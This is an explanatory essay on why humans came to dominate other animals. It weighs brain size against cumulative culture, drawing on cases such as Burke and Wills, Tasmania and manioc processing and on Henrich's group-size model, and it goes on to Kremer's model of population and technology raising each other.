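Better brains alone don't seem to explain human power, which came long after them. *Through Time and Across Traits* (Ben-Dor and Barkai, 2026) reviews evidence that a sustained increase in brain size began about two million years ago and roughly doubled brain volume. Skulls from Morocco show that some people had brains of about modern size 300,000 years ago. But humans were fairly rare for about 96 percent of the time since then, and there were probably only a few million of them when farming began some 12,000 years ago.

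Since the end of the last ice age, average human brain size has fallen slightly, while the population has grown more than a thousandfold. Brain size therefore cannot by itself explain that growth.

One reply is that brain size is a crude measure and that the brain's organisation may have changed later. *From hominins to humans* (Sterelny, 2011) discusses the gap between the first anatomically modern humans and the first signs of modern behaviour, which archaeologists have long debated. A late change in the brain might explain that gap but would not explain farming. People in the Middle East, China and the Americas took up farming independently, long after their ancestors had separated, so the ability to farm was probably much older than the practice.

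The timing of human expansion also counts in favour of the hypothesis. According to *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011), people left Africa between 60,000 and 50,000 years ago, reached Australia by 45,000 years ago and the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago. Bodies do not adapt to Arctic winters that quickly, so these people must have relied mainly on clothing, shelter and knowledge. Pinker adds that large animals are thought to have died out in many places soon after humans arrived. Even small human populations were therefore dangerous to large animals. Boyd and colleagues agree that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, but they deny that anyone is clever enough to work out alone how to live in places like the Arctic.

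Ben-Dor and Barkai raise a different objection about timing. They argue that a problem that stays the same size cannot explain why brains kept growing for so long, and that the cognitive niche explanation has this weakness. That seems unfair to Pinker's version, in which every gain in know-how makes language and cooperation more valuable, and so increases the benefit of an even better brain.

### The missing relatives

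Comparisons with chimpanzees make humans look more isolated than they used to be. The two lines separated roughly six million years ago, and for most of the time since, several human-like species were alive at once. Neanderthals, Denisovans and the small *Homo floresiensis* of Indonesia all survived into the last 100,000 years. Minds do not fossilise, as *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* points out, so researchers must infer much of their history from living species, but the species that would be most informative are extinct.

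The fossils suggest that brain size grew in many small steps rather than one great leap. In an analysis that Ben-Dor and Barkai cite, between 64 and 88 percent of the growth took place within lineages, rather than through larger-brained species replacing smaller-brained ones. The growth looks like a jump now because the intermediate forms have died out.

Humans may have caused some of these extinctions. A species that can use reasoning to get almost any food competes with all its close relatives at once, and if it drives them out, it will look unique even if its advantage was small. The evidence for this is incomplete. A changing climate and small populations may have driven the Neanderthals to extinction, and modern humans partly absorbed them through interbreeding, which is why most people outside Africa carry about 2 percent Neanderthal DNA. Neanderthal brains were also about as large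 as those of modern humans, so even if modern humans did outcompete them, brain size was not the reason.

If competition was the cause, a small advantage could have been enough to displace a close rival. The present gap between humans and gorillas would then be a poor guide to how large an advantage a species needs to become dominant.

### What a human brain makes possible

Apes raised in human homes give the clearest evidence that the individual brain matters. They have much of what a child has, including people who talk to them and show them how things work. Some learn to follow pointing and use simple signs, but none has learned to use language as an ordinary five-year-old does. Because human surroundings do not close this gap, individual brains must explain part of it.

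It is less clear which mental ability makes that difference. It could be the causal reasoning that Pinker emphasises or the skill at learning from others that Herrmann and colleagues found in small children. *The origins of human cumulative culture* argues that many distinctive human abilities evolved because people already depended on knowledge from others, which would make them partly a result of culture.

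Whichever ability came first, humans had it long before they became numerous. The human brain can explain why humans rather than chimpanzees spread into the Arctic and could eventually build cities, but it cannot explain why people with nearly the same brains lived as scattered hunters for most of their history and now number eight billion.

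## How much of human power comes from culture and cooperation?

The main rival to the cognitive niche hypothesis is the *cultural niche* hypothesis, which holds that humans succeed mainly by learning from others the knowledge that earlier generations accumulated. Boyd and colleagues set it out in 2011, and one of them, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, extended it in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). In *The swashbuckling anthropologist*, Clarke and Heyes (2017) summarise Henrich's view that the products of cumulative culture, not individual cleverness, let humans dominate most of the creatures around them.

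*Cumulative culture* means knowledge and practices that people improve over generations until no one could have invented them alone. Boyd and colleagues ask the reader to imagine being stranded in November on King William Island, in Arctic Canada, where winter months average −25 to −35 °C. The Inuit who lived there wore layers of caribou skin, which they collected in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. They had no wood to burn, so they heated their snow houses and melted ice for water with stone lamps that burned seal fat. To get the fat, a hunter had to find a seal's breathing hole, stand still over it, sometimes for hours, and strike with a harpoon that had a detachable head.

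These skills depend on one another. A hunter needs good clothes to wait for a seal, and he needs seals to fuel his lamp. A newcomer would need most of these skills in the first winter, with little chance to learn them by trial and error.

The two hypotheses differ most clearly over how well people understand the techniques they use. If humans succeed by working things out, someone should know why each part of a technique matters and pass the reason on. Boyd and colleagues instead expect people to follow many good techniques without knowing why they work.

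### Explorers in other people's country

The Burke expedition is often used to show what happens to clever people without local knowledge. Robert O'Hara Burke left Melbourne in August 1860 with 27 camels to cross Australia from south to north. He and three companions reached the Gulf of Carpentaria the following February. Charles Gray died on the way back, and the other three, Burke, William Wills and John King, reached their depot on Cooper Creek about nine hours after the men waiting there had given up and left.

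Henrich and McElreath, in *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution* (2003), describe how the explorers Burke, Wills and King tried to live off the land. They failed to trap birds or rats, and could not work out how to catch the fish that the local Yandruwandha people kept giving them. They came to depend on nardoo, a fern whose spore cases the Yandruwandha made into bread. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the explorers did not prepare it in a way that reduces the enzyme. Burke and Wills died around the end of June 1861, probably of starvation and beriberi, the disease caused by a lack of this vitamin. King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

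The explorers felt little hunger to warn them about the nardoo. The Friends of the Australian National Botanic Gardens' *Burke and Wills and Nardoo* quotes Wills's diary, in which he called starving on it "by no means unpleasant", apart from the weakness. It also explains that the Yandruwandha's preparation only partly removes the enzyme, and that their varied diet supplied vitamins too. So preparing nardoo correctly might not have been enough to save the explorers.

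The story is good evidence that intelligent, desperate men can fail to discover in two months how to live in a place where others live well, though it is poor evidence about what they could have discovered with more time and better health. Burke also made avoidable mistakes, and the expedition failed at cooperation as well as at invention. The National Museum of Australia's *Burke and Wills* notes that he had no experience of exploration, that his supply party set out months late, and that the explorers met the Yandruwandha's offers of help with suspicion and sometimes hostility. The small party that went to the Gulf had no Aboriginal members, which *The Aboriginal Story of Burke and Wills* (2013) treats as a serious weakness.

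Two expeditions to King William Island allow a closer comparison. In 1846 ice trapped Sir John Franklin's two ships there, with a large library and supplies meant to last three years. Everyone eventually died, mostly of starvation and scurvy. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903 and learned from the local Inuit how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds. His crew survived. This learning surely helped, but Amundsen had only six men to feed, while Franklin had more than a hundred. The Inuit lived in small groups, so Franklin's crews might have starved even with perfect local knowledge.

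The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a stronger case, since they had lived in the Arctic all their lives. An epidemic in the 1820s apparently killed many of the older people who knew how to make things, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their belongings. For about 40 years afterwards the Polar Inuit had no kayaks, bows or leisters, which are three-pronged fishing spears. They remembered these tools but could not remake them, even though the streams had plenty of fish and their population was shrinking. Around 1862 a group of Inuit arrived from Baffin Island with the missing skills. The Polar Inuit started using the tools again at once, and their numbers grew.

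Inexperience and prejudice cannot explain this loss. But the group was small, and 40 years is less than two generations, so a larger group, or the same group with more time, might have made the tools again.

### Recipes that nobody understands

Manioc, also called cassava, is a South American root crop whose bitter varieties contain enough cyanide to poison people. Henrich's book describes how Tukanoan women in the Amazon make the roots safe to eat. They scrape and grate them, wash the pulp to separate starch, fibre and liquid, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. This takes about a quarter of their day, and they traditionally did it without knowing the chemistry.

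Badly prepared manioc can poison people quickly or slowly. In *The Secret of Our Evolutionary Success Is Faith* (Nautilus), Henrich calls the slow kind particularly insidious because it can come from manioc that tastes fine. If a woman skips the last steps of preparation, she saves hours of work every day and nobody falls ill at first. The damage, which can include paralysis of the legs, appears much later, and she would have great trouble tracing it to the missing steps. Someone who copies the full method faithfully therefore does better than someone who experiments and trusts the results. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages*, count manioc processing among the practices that a culture has to maintain in the face of individual intelligence.

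This account explains the end of the process better than the beginning. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier objects in Cognition and Culture's *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?* that the steps up to and including boiling remove most of the cyanide, and that people can notice the effect because the food becomes less bitter and stops making them violently sick. People could therefore have invented these steps through ordinary reasoning, even if it took many people. The later steps are harder to explain this way, although they may have survived partly for another reason, such as making bread that keeps better.

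A recipe can even improve without anyone understanding it, because people can copy those who succeed. Boyd and colleagues imagine an archer whose uncle's bow shoots further than his own. The uncle's bow is thicker, tapers less, and has a different plait in the sinew that strengthens its back. The archer copies all three features, although only the plait makes a difference. If he also copies something useful from a skilled hunter in the next village, he may make a better bow than anyone has before.

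Children seem well suited to this kind of learning. When an adult opens a puzzle box using some needless movements, children copy those too, while chimpanzees mostly skip them and get the reward more efficiently. Skipping steps that seem needless is more sensible with a puzzle box, but it would be dangerous when preparing manioc.

### A model of how skills disappear

If skills survive only through copying, a group might lose them by becoming too small. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) models this process to explain the history of Tasmania. People walked there about 34,000 years ago, when it was joined to Australia, and rising seas cut it off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items, while Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Henrich assumes that both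 groups had the same mental abilities and proposes that the difference came from the number of people they could learn from.

In the model, everyone in each generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the one before. Most learners end up worse than this expert. A few do better, through luck or experiment, and the best of them becomes the expert whom the next generation copies. The average skill then changes in each generation by

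Δ*z̄* = −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*),

where

- *z̄* is the average skill of the group
- *α* is how far the most common result of copying falls below the expert's skill, so it is large for skills that are hard to learn
- *β* is how widely the results of copying vary
- *N* is the number of people who learn from one another.

Henrich derived the formula by assuming that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The most skilled of *N* people is then expected to exceed the group's average by *β* ln *N*. The most common copy falls short of that person's skill by *α*, but lucky learners raise the average copy by 0.577*β*. Adding the two gains and subtracting the loss gives the change in average skill. A larger *β* helps because people copy the best results and ignore the worst, so a group gains when its members make different mistakes.

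Skill holds steady when the change is zero, which happens at a population of

*N*\* = exp(*α*/*β* − 0.577).

In groups smaller than *N*\*, the skill declines. The threshold is exp(6.423), or about 616 people, for *α*/*β* = 7, and exp(8.423), or about 4,550, for *α*/*β* = 9. The table also shows the change in skill, in units of *β*, for groups of 4,000 and 1,000.

| *α*/*β* | Threshold *N*\* | Change with 4,000 people | Change with 1,000 people |
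|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 616 | +1.87 | +0.49 |
| 8 | 1,670 | +0.87 | −0.51 |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.13 | −1.51 |

If a population fell from 4,000 people to 1,000, the easiest skill would improve more slowly and the middle one would start to decline. The population could not maintain the hardest skill at either size. Isolation can therefore destroy some skills while others keep improving, and Henrich points out that Tasmanian stone tools did become somewhat finer. The population needed to maintain a skill grows exponentially with *α*/*β*, so each increase of one in *α*/*β* requires about 2.7 times as many people.

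Nobody had measured *α* or *β* for a real skill, so these numbers only illustrate how the model works. Henrich did estimate *N*. He started from about 4,000 Tasmanians at the time of European contact and got 1,000 by leaving out children and one sex, since men and women had different tasks. Leaving out older people who rarely learned new skills reduced this to 800. A group of 800 could maintain skills with *α*/*β* up to about 7.3, and a group of 1,000 up to about 7.5.

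Houkes (2012), in *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*, notices a tension between the model and the stories about lost explorers. Those stories suggest that an individual can invent only so much, but the model sets no upper limit on how far one lucky learner can surpass the expert. Very large leaps are extremely rare in the model, so the conflict has little effect on the calculations. However, the model derives the effect of group size from differences in how well people copy, and does not explain why some inventions are beyond any individual.

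### Did Tasmanians lose their most difficult skills?

The Tasmanian record is a weaker test of the model than it first appears, because Henrich groups technologies that Tasmanians had lost with ones they never developed. His list includes bone tools, cold-weather clothing, fishing spears, nets and boomerangs, but the evidence for loss is clearest for bone tools. One site, Rocky Cape, had one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen by 4,000 years ago. After that, bone tools disappeared.

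Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, argue that bone points are the only type of artefact Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that they were easy to make. The maker broke a long bone and rubbed the end on something rough. Tasmanians kept weaving baskets, building bark canoes and passing on many songs and dances, all of which were probably harder to learn. If the model were right, Tasmanians should have lost the difficult skills first.

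Henrich can reply that bone tools mattered because people used them to make other things, possibly including fitted winter clothes. He also notes that fish had once been an important food in Tasmania, but fish bones disappear from sites there by about 3,800 years ago. Another archaeologist has suggested that the earlier fish came from the stomachs of seals that people had butchered. Henrich answers that seal bones still appear at the sites after fish bones disappear. The two sides also disagree about the boats, which Henrich describes as crude rafts and Vaesen and colleagues describe as seaworthy canoes.

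Henrich's comparison of Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, makes it less likely that Tasmanians were better off without these tools in their climate, as some researchers have argued. Tierra del Fuego is further from the equator and also has a cold, windy coast, yet its people had bows, barbed spears, seal nets and sewn clothing. They also had regular contact with groups to the north, which fits the idea that contact matters, but the two places differ in too many ways for the comparison to settle the cause.

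### Evidence from other groups

Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared ten island societies in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010). Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 types of tool for getting food from the sea, while Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Larger populations generally had more types, but Yap had 43 for about 4,800 people while the Trobriand Islands had only 19 for 8,000. The sample is small, and Hawaii is so much larger than the others that it strongly influences the result.

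Derex and colleagues varied group size while holding other conditions constant in *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity* (2013). In their computer game, players saw how to make an arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, then played in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 in which they could learn from each other. Larger groups lost less of what they had seen, improved on it more often, and were more likely to keep both skills. This is good evidence that larger groups can maintain more complex culture. However, players could easily compare results, so conditions were close to ideal for copying the best.

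Vaesen and colleagues doubt that small societies meet those conditions. Field studies suggest that children in these societies learn mostly from their parents, and simulations in which people copy only a parent, or whatever most others do, show no link between population and skill. Henrich's original paper found that if people copy the expert only part of the time and their parents otherwise, skill changes more slowly but the threshold stays the same. However, his formula gives no change in skill when everyone copies a parent, which implies that children lose no skill, on average, when they learn from their parents. If they do lose some, as seems likely, a group would need many more people to maintain its skill.

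Vaesen and colleagues also collected eight studies that had tested population size alongside at least one other possible cause of complex technology. Two of them, including the one from Oceania, found an effect of population size. The other six did not, and four of those found a link only with environmental risk. In those four, people had more complex tools where food supplies failed more often. Even the two positive results might reflect specialisation, since larger societies can support full-time carpenters and smiths.

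These tests may be unfair to the model because *N* counts everyone who learns from one another. A small band with many neighbours can have a large *N*, and counting only the members of one ethnic group would leave out many of those people. This broad definition also makes the model harder to refute, because critics can rarely measure how many people in the past exchanged skills. The evidence supports the claim that a group can lose some of its knowledge when it is isolated, but not the use of population size alone to predict how complex a group's technology will be.

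### Cooperation

Contact is useful only if people tolerate each other long enough to learn. *The origins of human cumulative culture* reports that a male chimpanzee may see about 20 other males use tools in his lifetime, compared with over 300 for a hunter-gatherer. Chimpanzee groups are often hostile to their neighbours, and low-ranking animals cannot easily sit close to a dominant one and watch. Hunter-gatherer families move camp every 16 days on average and often live beside people who are not relatives. In Henrich's model, increasing a group from 20 people to 300 raises the *α*/*β* of the hardest skill it can maintain from about 3.6 to about 6.3.

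Some societies work hard to maintain distant contacts. Among the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari, a person may keep up to 15 exchange partners, some of them 160 kilometres away. About 70 percent of personal possessions came through such exchanges. Cooperation also lets people divide knowledge among themselves. A healer does not have to make good arrows if she can rely on someone who does, so the group can know far more than any one member.

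The paper also argues that chimpanzees copy each other imprecisely mainly because of hierarchy, rather than a mental limit. Young chimpanzees do imitate the way mothers handle infants, and tolerant mothers let them watch closely. Hierarchy probably explains part of the gap between chimpanzee and human copying, but not the part that remains when apes grow up in human homes.

### What other animals learn from each other

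Boyd and colleagues wrote in 2011 that there were no convincing examples of other animals building up behaviour that individuals could not learn alone. That claim looks less secure now. In *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, Mesoudi and Thornton (2018) propose four minimum requirements for cumulative cultural evolution: an individual changes its behaviour, others learn the change, performance improves, and the cycle repeats.

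Homing pigeons met all four. In an experiment by Takao Sasaki and Dora Biro, one pigeon flew home 12 times and then made 12 flights with an inexperienced partner. The researchers next replaced the more experienced bird with a new one, and repeated this for five generations. These chains ended up with shorter routes than single birds or fixed pairs that had made just as many flights. The new birds helped to improve the route as well as preserve it.

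A 2024 experiment tested whether animals can learn from others something that they do not invent alone. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Alice Bridges and colleagues gave bees a box that they could open only by pushing one tab aside and then a second. The first push brought no reward. Bees without a demonstrator never opened the box, even after up to 24 days. The researchers had to reward the first step temporarily to train demonstrators, but a third of the bees that watched a demonstrator learned both steps without that extra reward.

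Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 66 chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary, in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball in, and push the drawer shut. None managed it in three months. After the researchers trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, 14 others learned the skill.

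In both experiments, humans introduced the skill. The results show that bees and chimpanzees can pass on a skill they had failed to discover, but not that they would ever accumulate such skills by themselves. These findings do rule out one simple explanation of human dominance, that only humans can learn what they could not invent, because bees can do so too, at least in a laboratory.

In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (2024), Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman accept that other animals accumulate culture, but argue that animal traditions soon stop developing, whereas human culture keeps opening up new possibilities. The pigeons, for example, have nothing left to improve once their route is straight. People who invent the car also create a need for better tyres, roads and traffic laws, and they can use parts of one invention in another. Mesoudi and Thornton,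 who give the example of tyres, found no experiment in which another species had done this.

Human culture has kept developing so far, but no evidence can show that it will do so forever. For a long time it seemed to change very little. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, in *The cultural evolution of technology*, remark that until recently human artefacts were not obviously more complex than those of animals with little intelligence and no culture. Termites, for example, build elaborate, well-ventilated mounds, but they evolved that ability genetically, while people can change a design within a lifetime.

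### Does culture replace intelligence as the explanation?

Copying cannot be the whole explanation, because somebody has to produce something worth copying. The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed this with a simple model, which Henrich and McElreath describe. Suppose some animals learn for themselves, which takes effort, and others copy them with less effort. Copiers do very well while they are rare, so copying spreads. But as more animals copy other copiers, they more often pick up behaviour that suited past conditions. Copying stops spreading when copiers do only as well as animals that learn for themselves. At that point the average animal is no better off than if copying had never evolved.

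Culture raises average fitness only if it does more than save people the effort of learning for themselves. It can do this if individuals learn for themselves when that is easy and copy when it is hard. It can also do this if each generation starts from the best existing design and improves it, which is usually easier than inventing a good design from nothing. Both require individuals who can learn and judge. Richerson and Boyd add that individual learning matters most when a useful innovation is new, because there are few people to copy it from.

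Boyd and colleagues tell a story about kayaks that shows how closely reasoning and cultural learning are mixed. Hunters in West Greenland could not fire guns from kayaks because the boat swung off course while they aimed. In 1824 one of them, Jens Reimer, tried trailing a line behind his kayak, and then fastened a wooden plate to the stern in imitation of European rudders. It worked badly. Younger hunters copied him, but their versions were even cruder, and they hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. The hidden plates turned out to keep the kayak steady, and hunters refined them over the next 50 years. Reimer had reasoned about the problem and borrowed from another culture without solving it, and the hunters who found the answer by accident still had to recognize that it was useful.

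Large human brains also depend on culture. Children with large brains need a lot of food, and Richerson and Boyd argue that human mothers can raise them because fathers, grandmothers and others help to provide it, using tools and skills learned from other people. Without that help, human ancestors might never have evolved the brains that now make culture possible.

The dates are rough, but they fit a long process in which brains and culture developed together. In *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, Colagè and d'Errico (2025) assessed how people would have had to pass on 103 Old Stone Age practices. They conclude that people could explain things to each other, perhaps with both gestures and speech, at least 600,000 years ago, and that the period from 200,000 to 100,000 years ago was crucial for modern language. They acknowledge that modern archaeologists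 may misjudge how hard an ancient skill was to learn.

It therefore makes little sense to credit culture with some percentage of human power and intelligence with the rest. Burke and the Yandruwandha had the same kind of brain, and the Yandruwandha survived where he died because of what their culture had taught them. But an ape raised in the same home as a child doesn't learn to talk, because its brain is different. Intelligence, as defined in the argument from human dominance, also includes learning from others, so it is still part of the explanation under the cultural niche hypothesis. The intelligence that matters is that of many people over generations, rather than one individual's. For example, a single person has little power over a gorilla without a rifle, and it took generations of strangers to work out how to make one.

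## How did technology and population raise each other?

People had brains of about modern size long before they became numerous, and *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* describes technological progress as extremely slow for almost all of that time. Farming, metals, writing and cities all came in roughly the last 10,000 years.

One explanation is that technology and population raised each other. Better tools let the land feed more people, and a larger population invented more tools. Growth would have started very slowly because there were so few people at first. This explanation requires no change in the brain.

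### From fire to fossil fuels

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, collected estimates of world population over the past million years. The table lists them beside estimates of energy use that the geologist Earl Cook published in 1971. The last row gives the present world average for energy use, with the population from the United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024). All the early numbers are rough, and Cook's figures describe the leading societies of each period, so most people used less energy than the table shows.

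| Stage | World population (millions) | Energy per person (watts) |
|---|---|---|
| Food only, 1,000,000 years ago | 0.1 | 100 |
| Hunters with fire, 100,000 years ago | 1–3 | 240 |
| Early farmers, 5000 BC | 5 | 600 |
| Northwest Europe, 1400 | 350 | 1,300 |
| England, 1875 | 1,325 | 3,700 |
| United States, 1970 | 3,700 | 11,000 |
| World average, 2020s | 8,200 | 2,400 |

People used fire regularly by about 400,000 years ago. It kept them warm in cold regions, made more foods edible, and let them burn off old vegetation to attract game. Wooden spears survive from at least 200,000 years ago, and people in southern Africa may have had bows by 60,000 years ago. Projectile weapons let hunters kill large animals from a safer distance but added almost nothing to energy use, so energy use is an incomplete measure of power over other animals.

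Farming mostly increased population rather than living standards. By Kremer's figures, world population rose from about 4 million in 10,000 BC to 170 million in AD 1, but Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, notes that living standards seem to have risen very little for thousands of years. Barrett and Armstrong (2023), in *Climate change adaptation and the back of the invisible hand*, describe a spiral in which better food technology supports more people, who need more food and so have more reason to innovate and clear land.

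Writing appeared in Mesopotamia shortly before 3000 BC, when the world had perhaps 14 million people. Officials first used it for accounts. It also let knowledge survive when nobody remembered it, which reduces the copying losses in Henrich's model. But very few people could read until recent centuries, so writing probably affected invention slowly.

Before coal, firewood and fodder competed with food crops for land. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, finds that population followed one curve until about 1700 and then a much steeper one. If the earlier curve had continued, there would be about 0.8 billion people today instead of 8 billion. He attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, because population and carbon dioxide in the air rose in proportion to each other from 1700 to 2000.

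Coal is a poor explanation for the start of this acceleration. In Kremer's data, world population grew by 290 million between 1700 and 1800, and 170 million of that growth was in China, which burned little coal. Historians usually credit newly cleared land and American crops such as maize and sweet potatoes. Fossil fuels mattered more later. Nitrogen fertiliser, made mostly from natural gas and coal, now helps feed about half the world's people.

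Multiplying population by energy use per person gives a rough measure of total human power. Four million hunter-gatherers at 240 watts each used about a billion watts, roughly the output of one large power station. Humanity now uses about 20,000 times as much. Population grew about 2,000-fold and energy use per person only about tenfold, so most of the increase came from population growth.

### The extinction of large animals

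A few million people may have transformed life on most continents long before farming. According to *Destructive by nature?* (Cardini, 2025), almost 180 species of land animals weighing at least 45 kilograms died out between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago. They included mammoths, giant ground sloths and the largest known marsupial. Africa lost fewer species than Europe, and the Americas and Australasia lost the most. In South America, no plant-eater heavier than a tonne survived.

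Climate is the main alternative to humans as a cause of the extinctions. The last ice age reached its coldest point and then ended during this period, which changed habitats quickly. Archaeologists have found few sites with clear evidence that people and the extinct animals met, and they often cannot date either a species' disappearance or the arrival of people precisely enough to link the two. In North America, many extinctions came between about 13,000 and 11,000 years ago, when the climate was swinging sharply and hunters had recently spread across the continent. Cardini cites two recent modelling studies, one attributing the extinctions to climate and the other to humans.

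Climate doesn't easily explain why these animals died out when they did, since most had survived previous ice ages and the warm periods between them. Europe lost large species at least ten times faster than it had in the preceding 700,000 years. In Australia, most of the giant animals seem to have disappeared by about 40,000 years ago, soon after people arrived and long before the coldest part of the ice age. Islands are the clearest cases. Ground sloths survived in the Caribbean for thousands of years after their mainland relatives died out, and disappeared around the time people arrived. New Zealand's moa, giant flightless birds, died out within about two centuries of the first settlement around 1300, when the climate was fairly stable.

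Hunters could have driven large animals extinct without mass slaughter. Large animals breed slowly, so small losses add up. If hunting and a worsening climate together shrank a population of one million animals by 2 percent a year, the last one would die in under 700 years. Such slow hunting would leave few kill sites for archaeologists to find.

The evidence suggests that in most places the large animals would not have died out without humans, and that a changing climate made some species easier to wipe out. Cardini leaves the question open but assumes for the sake of argument that humans played a decisive role, which he says could mean that they only tipped the balance. The world then had perhaps half as many people as London has today. If humans were responsible, they came to dominate large animals well before most of the growth in population.

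### Kremer's model

Kremer turned the loop between technology and population into a model with two assumptions. The first comes from the economist Thomas Malthus, who held that population grows until food runs short. Let *p* be population and *A* the level of technology, and count all land as one unit. Output is

*Y* = *Ap*^*α*,

where *α* is between 0 and 1, because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Dividing by *p* gives income per person,

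*y* = *Ap*^(*α* − 1),

which falls as land becomes crowded. Suppose population grows when income is above some level *ȳ* and shrinks when it is below. It then settles where *y* = *ȳ*, at

*p* = (*A*/*ȳ*)^(1/(1 − *α*)).

If *α* is two-thirds, the exponent is 3, so doubling *A* lets the land support eight times as many people.

The second assumption concerns ideas. A plough design costs the same to invent whether a hundred people or a million people use it. Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, regardless of how many others there are. If *g* is research productivity per person, technology grows at the rate

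(d*A*/d*t*)/*A* = *gp*.

The first assumption makes population grow 1/(1 − *α*) times as fast as technology, so

(d*p*/d*t*)/*p* = *gp*/(1 − *α*).

The growth rate of population is therefore proportional to population itself. This is much faster than exponential growth, in which the growth rate stays constant. Writing *c* for *g*/(1 − *α*), the solution is

1/*p*(*t*) = 1/*p*₀ − *ct*,

where *p*₀ is the starting population. A population of size *p* doubles in 1/(2*cp*) years, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. The formula reaches infinity at *t* = 1/(*cp*₀), which means that the model must fail before then. Mathematicians call this pattern *hyperbolic growth*.

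Population growth still accelerates if each invention adds a fixed amount to technology, *A*, rather than raising it by a fixed percentage. The proportional effect of each invention then shrinks as technology improves, but with *α* at two-thirds, the growth rate of population is proportional to *p*^(2/3), which rises as population grows.

Large countries need not be richer or more inventive under this model. Kremer notes that Belgium had fewer people than Zaire but used technology from all over the world. Poverty can also make people less productive as inventors, which may explain why populous but poor countries produced little research.

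The economist Ester Boserup proposed instead that crowding forces people to adopt better methods. Kremer objects that if need drove invention, people would invent less as they became richer, whereas technological change and income have tended to rise together. Need could still explain when people adopted a method they already knew, such as farming a plot more intensively.

Kremer then tested the prediction against population data. His main estimate is that each additional billion people raised the annual population growth rate by 0.524 percentage points. The last column multiplies this figure by the population in billions, and the 2020 row extends the comparison beyond his data.

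| Year | Population (millions) | Estimated growth (% a year) | Growth predicted from population (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045 | 0.002 |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 2020 | 7,800 | under 1 | 4.1 |

The model fits well from 1500 to 1900 but poorly in the ancient world. In 1000 BC, population was growing about five times as fast as the model predicts. Kremer answers that the effects of wars and plagues average out over longer periods. By his figures, population growth averaged less than 0.001 percent a year before 10,000 BC, 0.037 percent from then to AD 1, and 0.073 percent from AD 1 to 1600.

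### Regions separated by the sea

World history provides only one series of data, so Kremer looked for populations that had developed separately. When the ice melted around 12,000 years ago, rising seas almost ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island nearby. If each region began with similar technology and the same number of people per square kilometre, the larger regions had more potential inventors and should have advanced faster.

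By 1500, regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Old World led, followed by the Americas with their cities and calendars, then the hunter-gatherers of Australia, then Tasmania. The people of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that if population had no effect, the four surviving regions would fall into this order by chance one time in 24.

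The model predicts each region's population less well. Kremer chose the value of *c* that gave the right density for the Old World and used it to predict the densities of the other regions.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² in 1500 | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | Set to match |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

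The model predicts Australia and Tasmania fairly well but gives the Americas less than a sixth of their estimated population. It also requires a value of *c* more than six times the one from the world data. Kremer suggests several reasons, including an underestimate of the starting population and poor contact across the Sahara, which would make the Old World less of a single unit.

A bigger problem is that a large continent has not only more inventors but also more wild plants and animals that people might domesticate. The Old World had wild horses, cattle and wheat, while Australia had very few promising species. This difference could produce the same ranking even if population had no effect on invention. Kremer adds ancient Japan as another isolated place that fell behind, but its early inhabitants made some of the oldest known pottery. The comparison supports the model, but four or five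 regions are too few to tell these explanations apart.

### Guesses about ancient populations

Most of Kremer's population figures come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, Guinnane (2021) calls the atlas's estimates for most countries before 1500 little more than guesses. The atlas uses the same growth between AD 1 and 1000 for 35 percent of countries, and it shows Austria gaining exactly 250,000 people every half-century from 1650 to 1800. McEvedy and Jones defended their world total for AD 1 partly because it fitted the exponential curve they expected.

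Kremer had considered this danger and correctly argued that filling gaps with an exponential curve would hide acceleration rather than create it, but that doesn't make the numbers reliable. Guinnane adds that the atlas's population estimates often came from beliefs about a region's economy, so using population to measure technology may partly assume the link it is meant to test.

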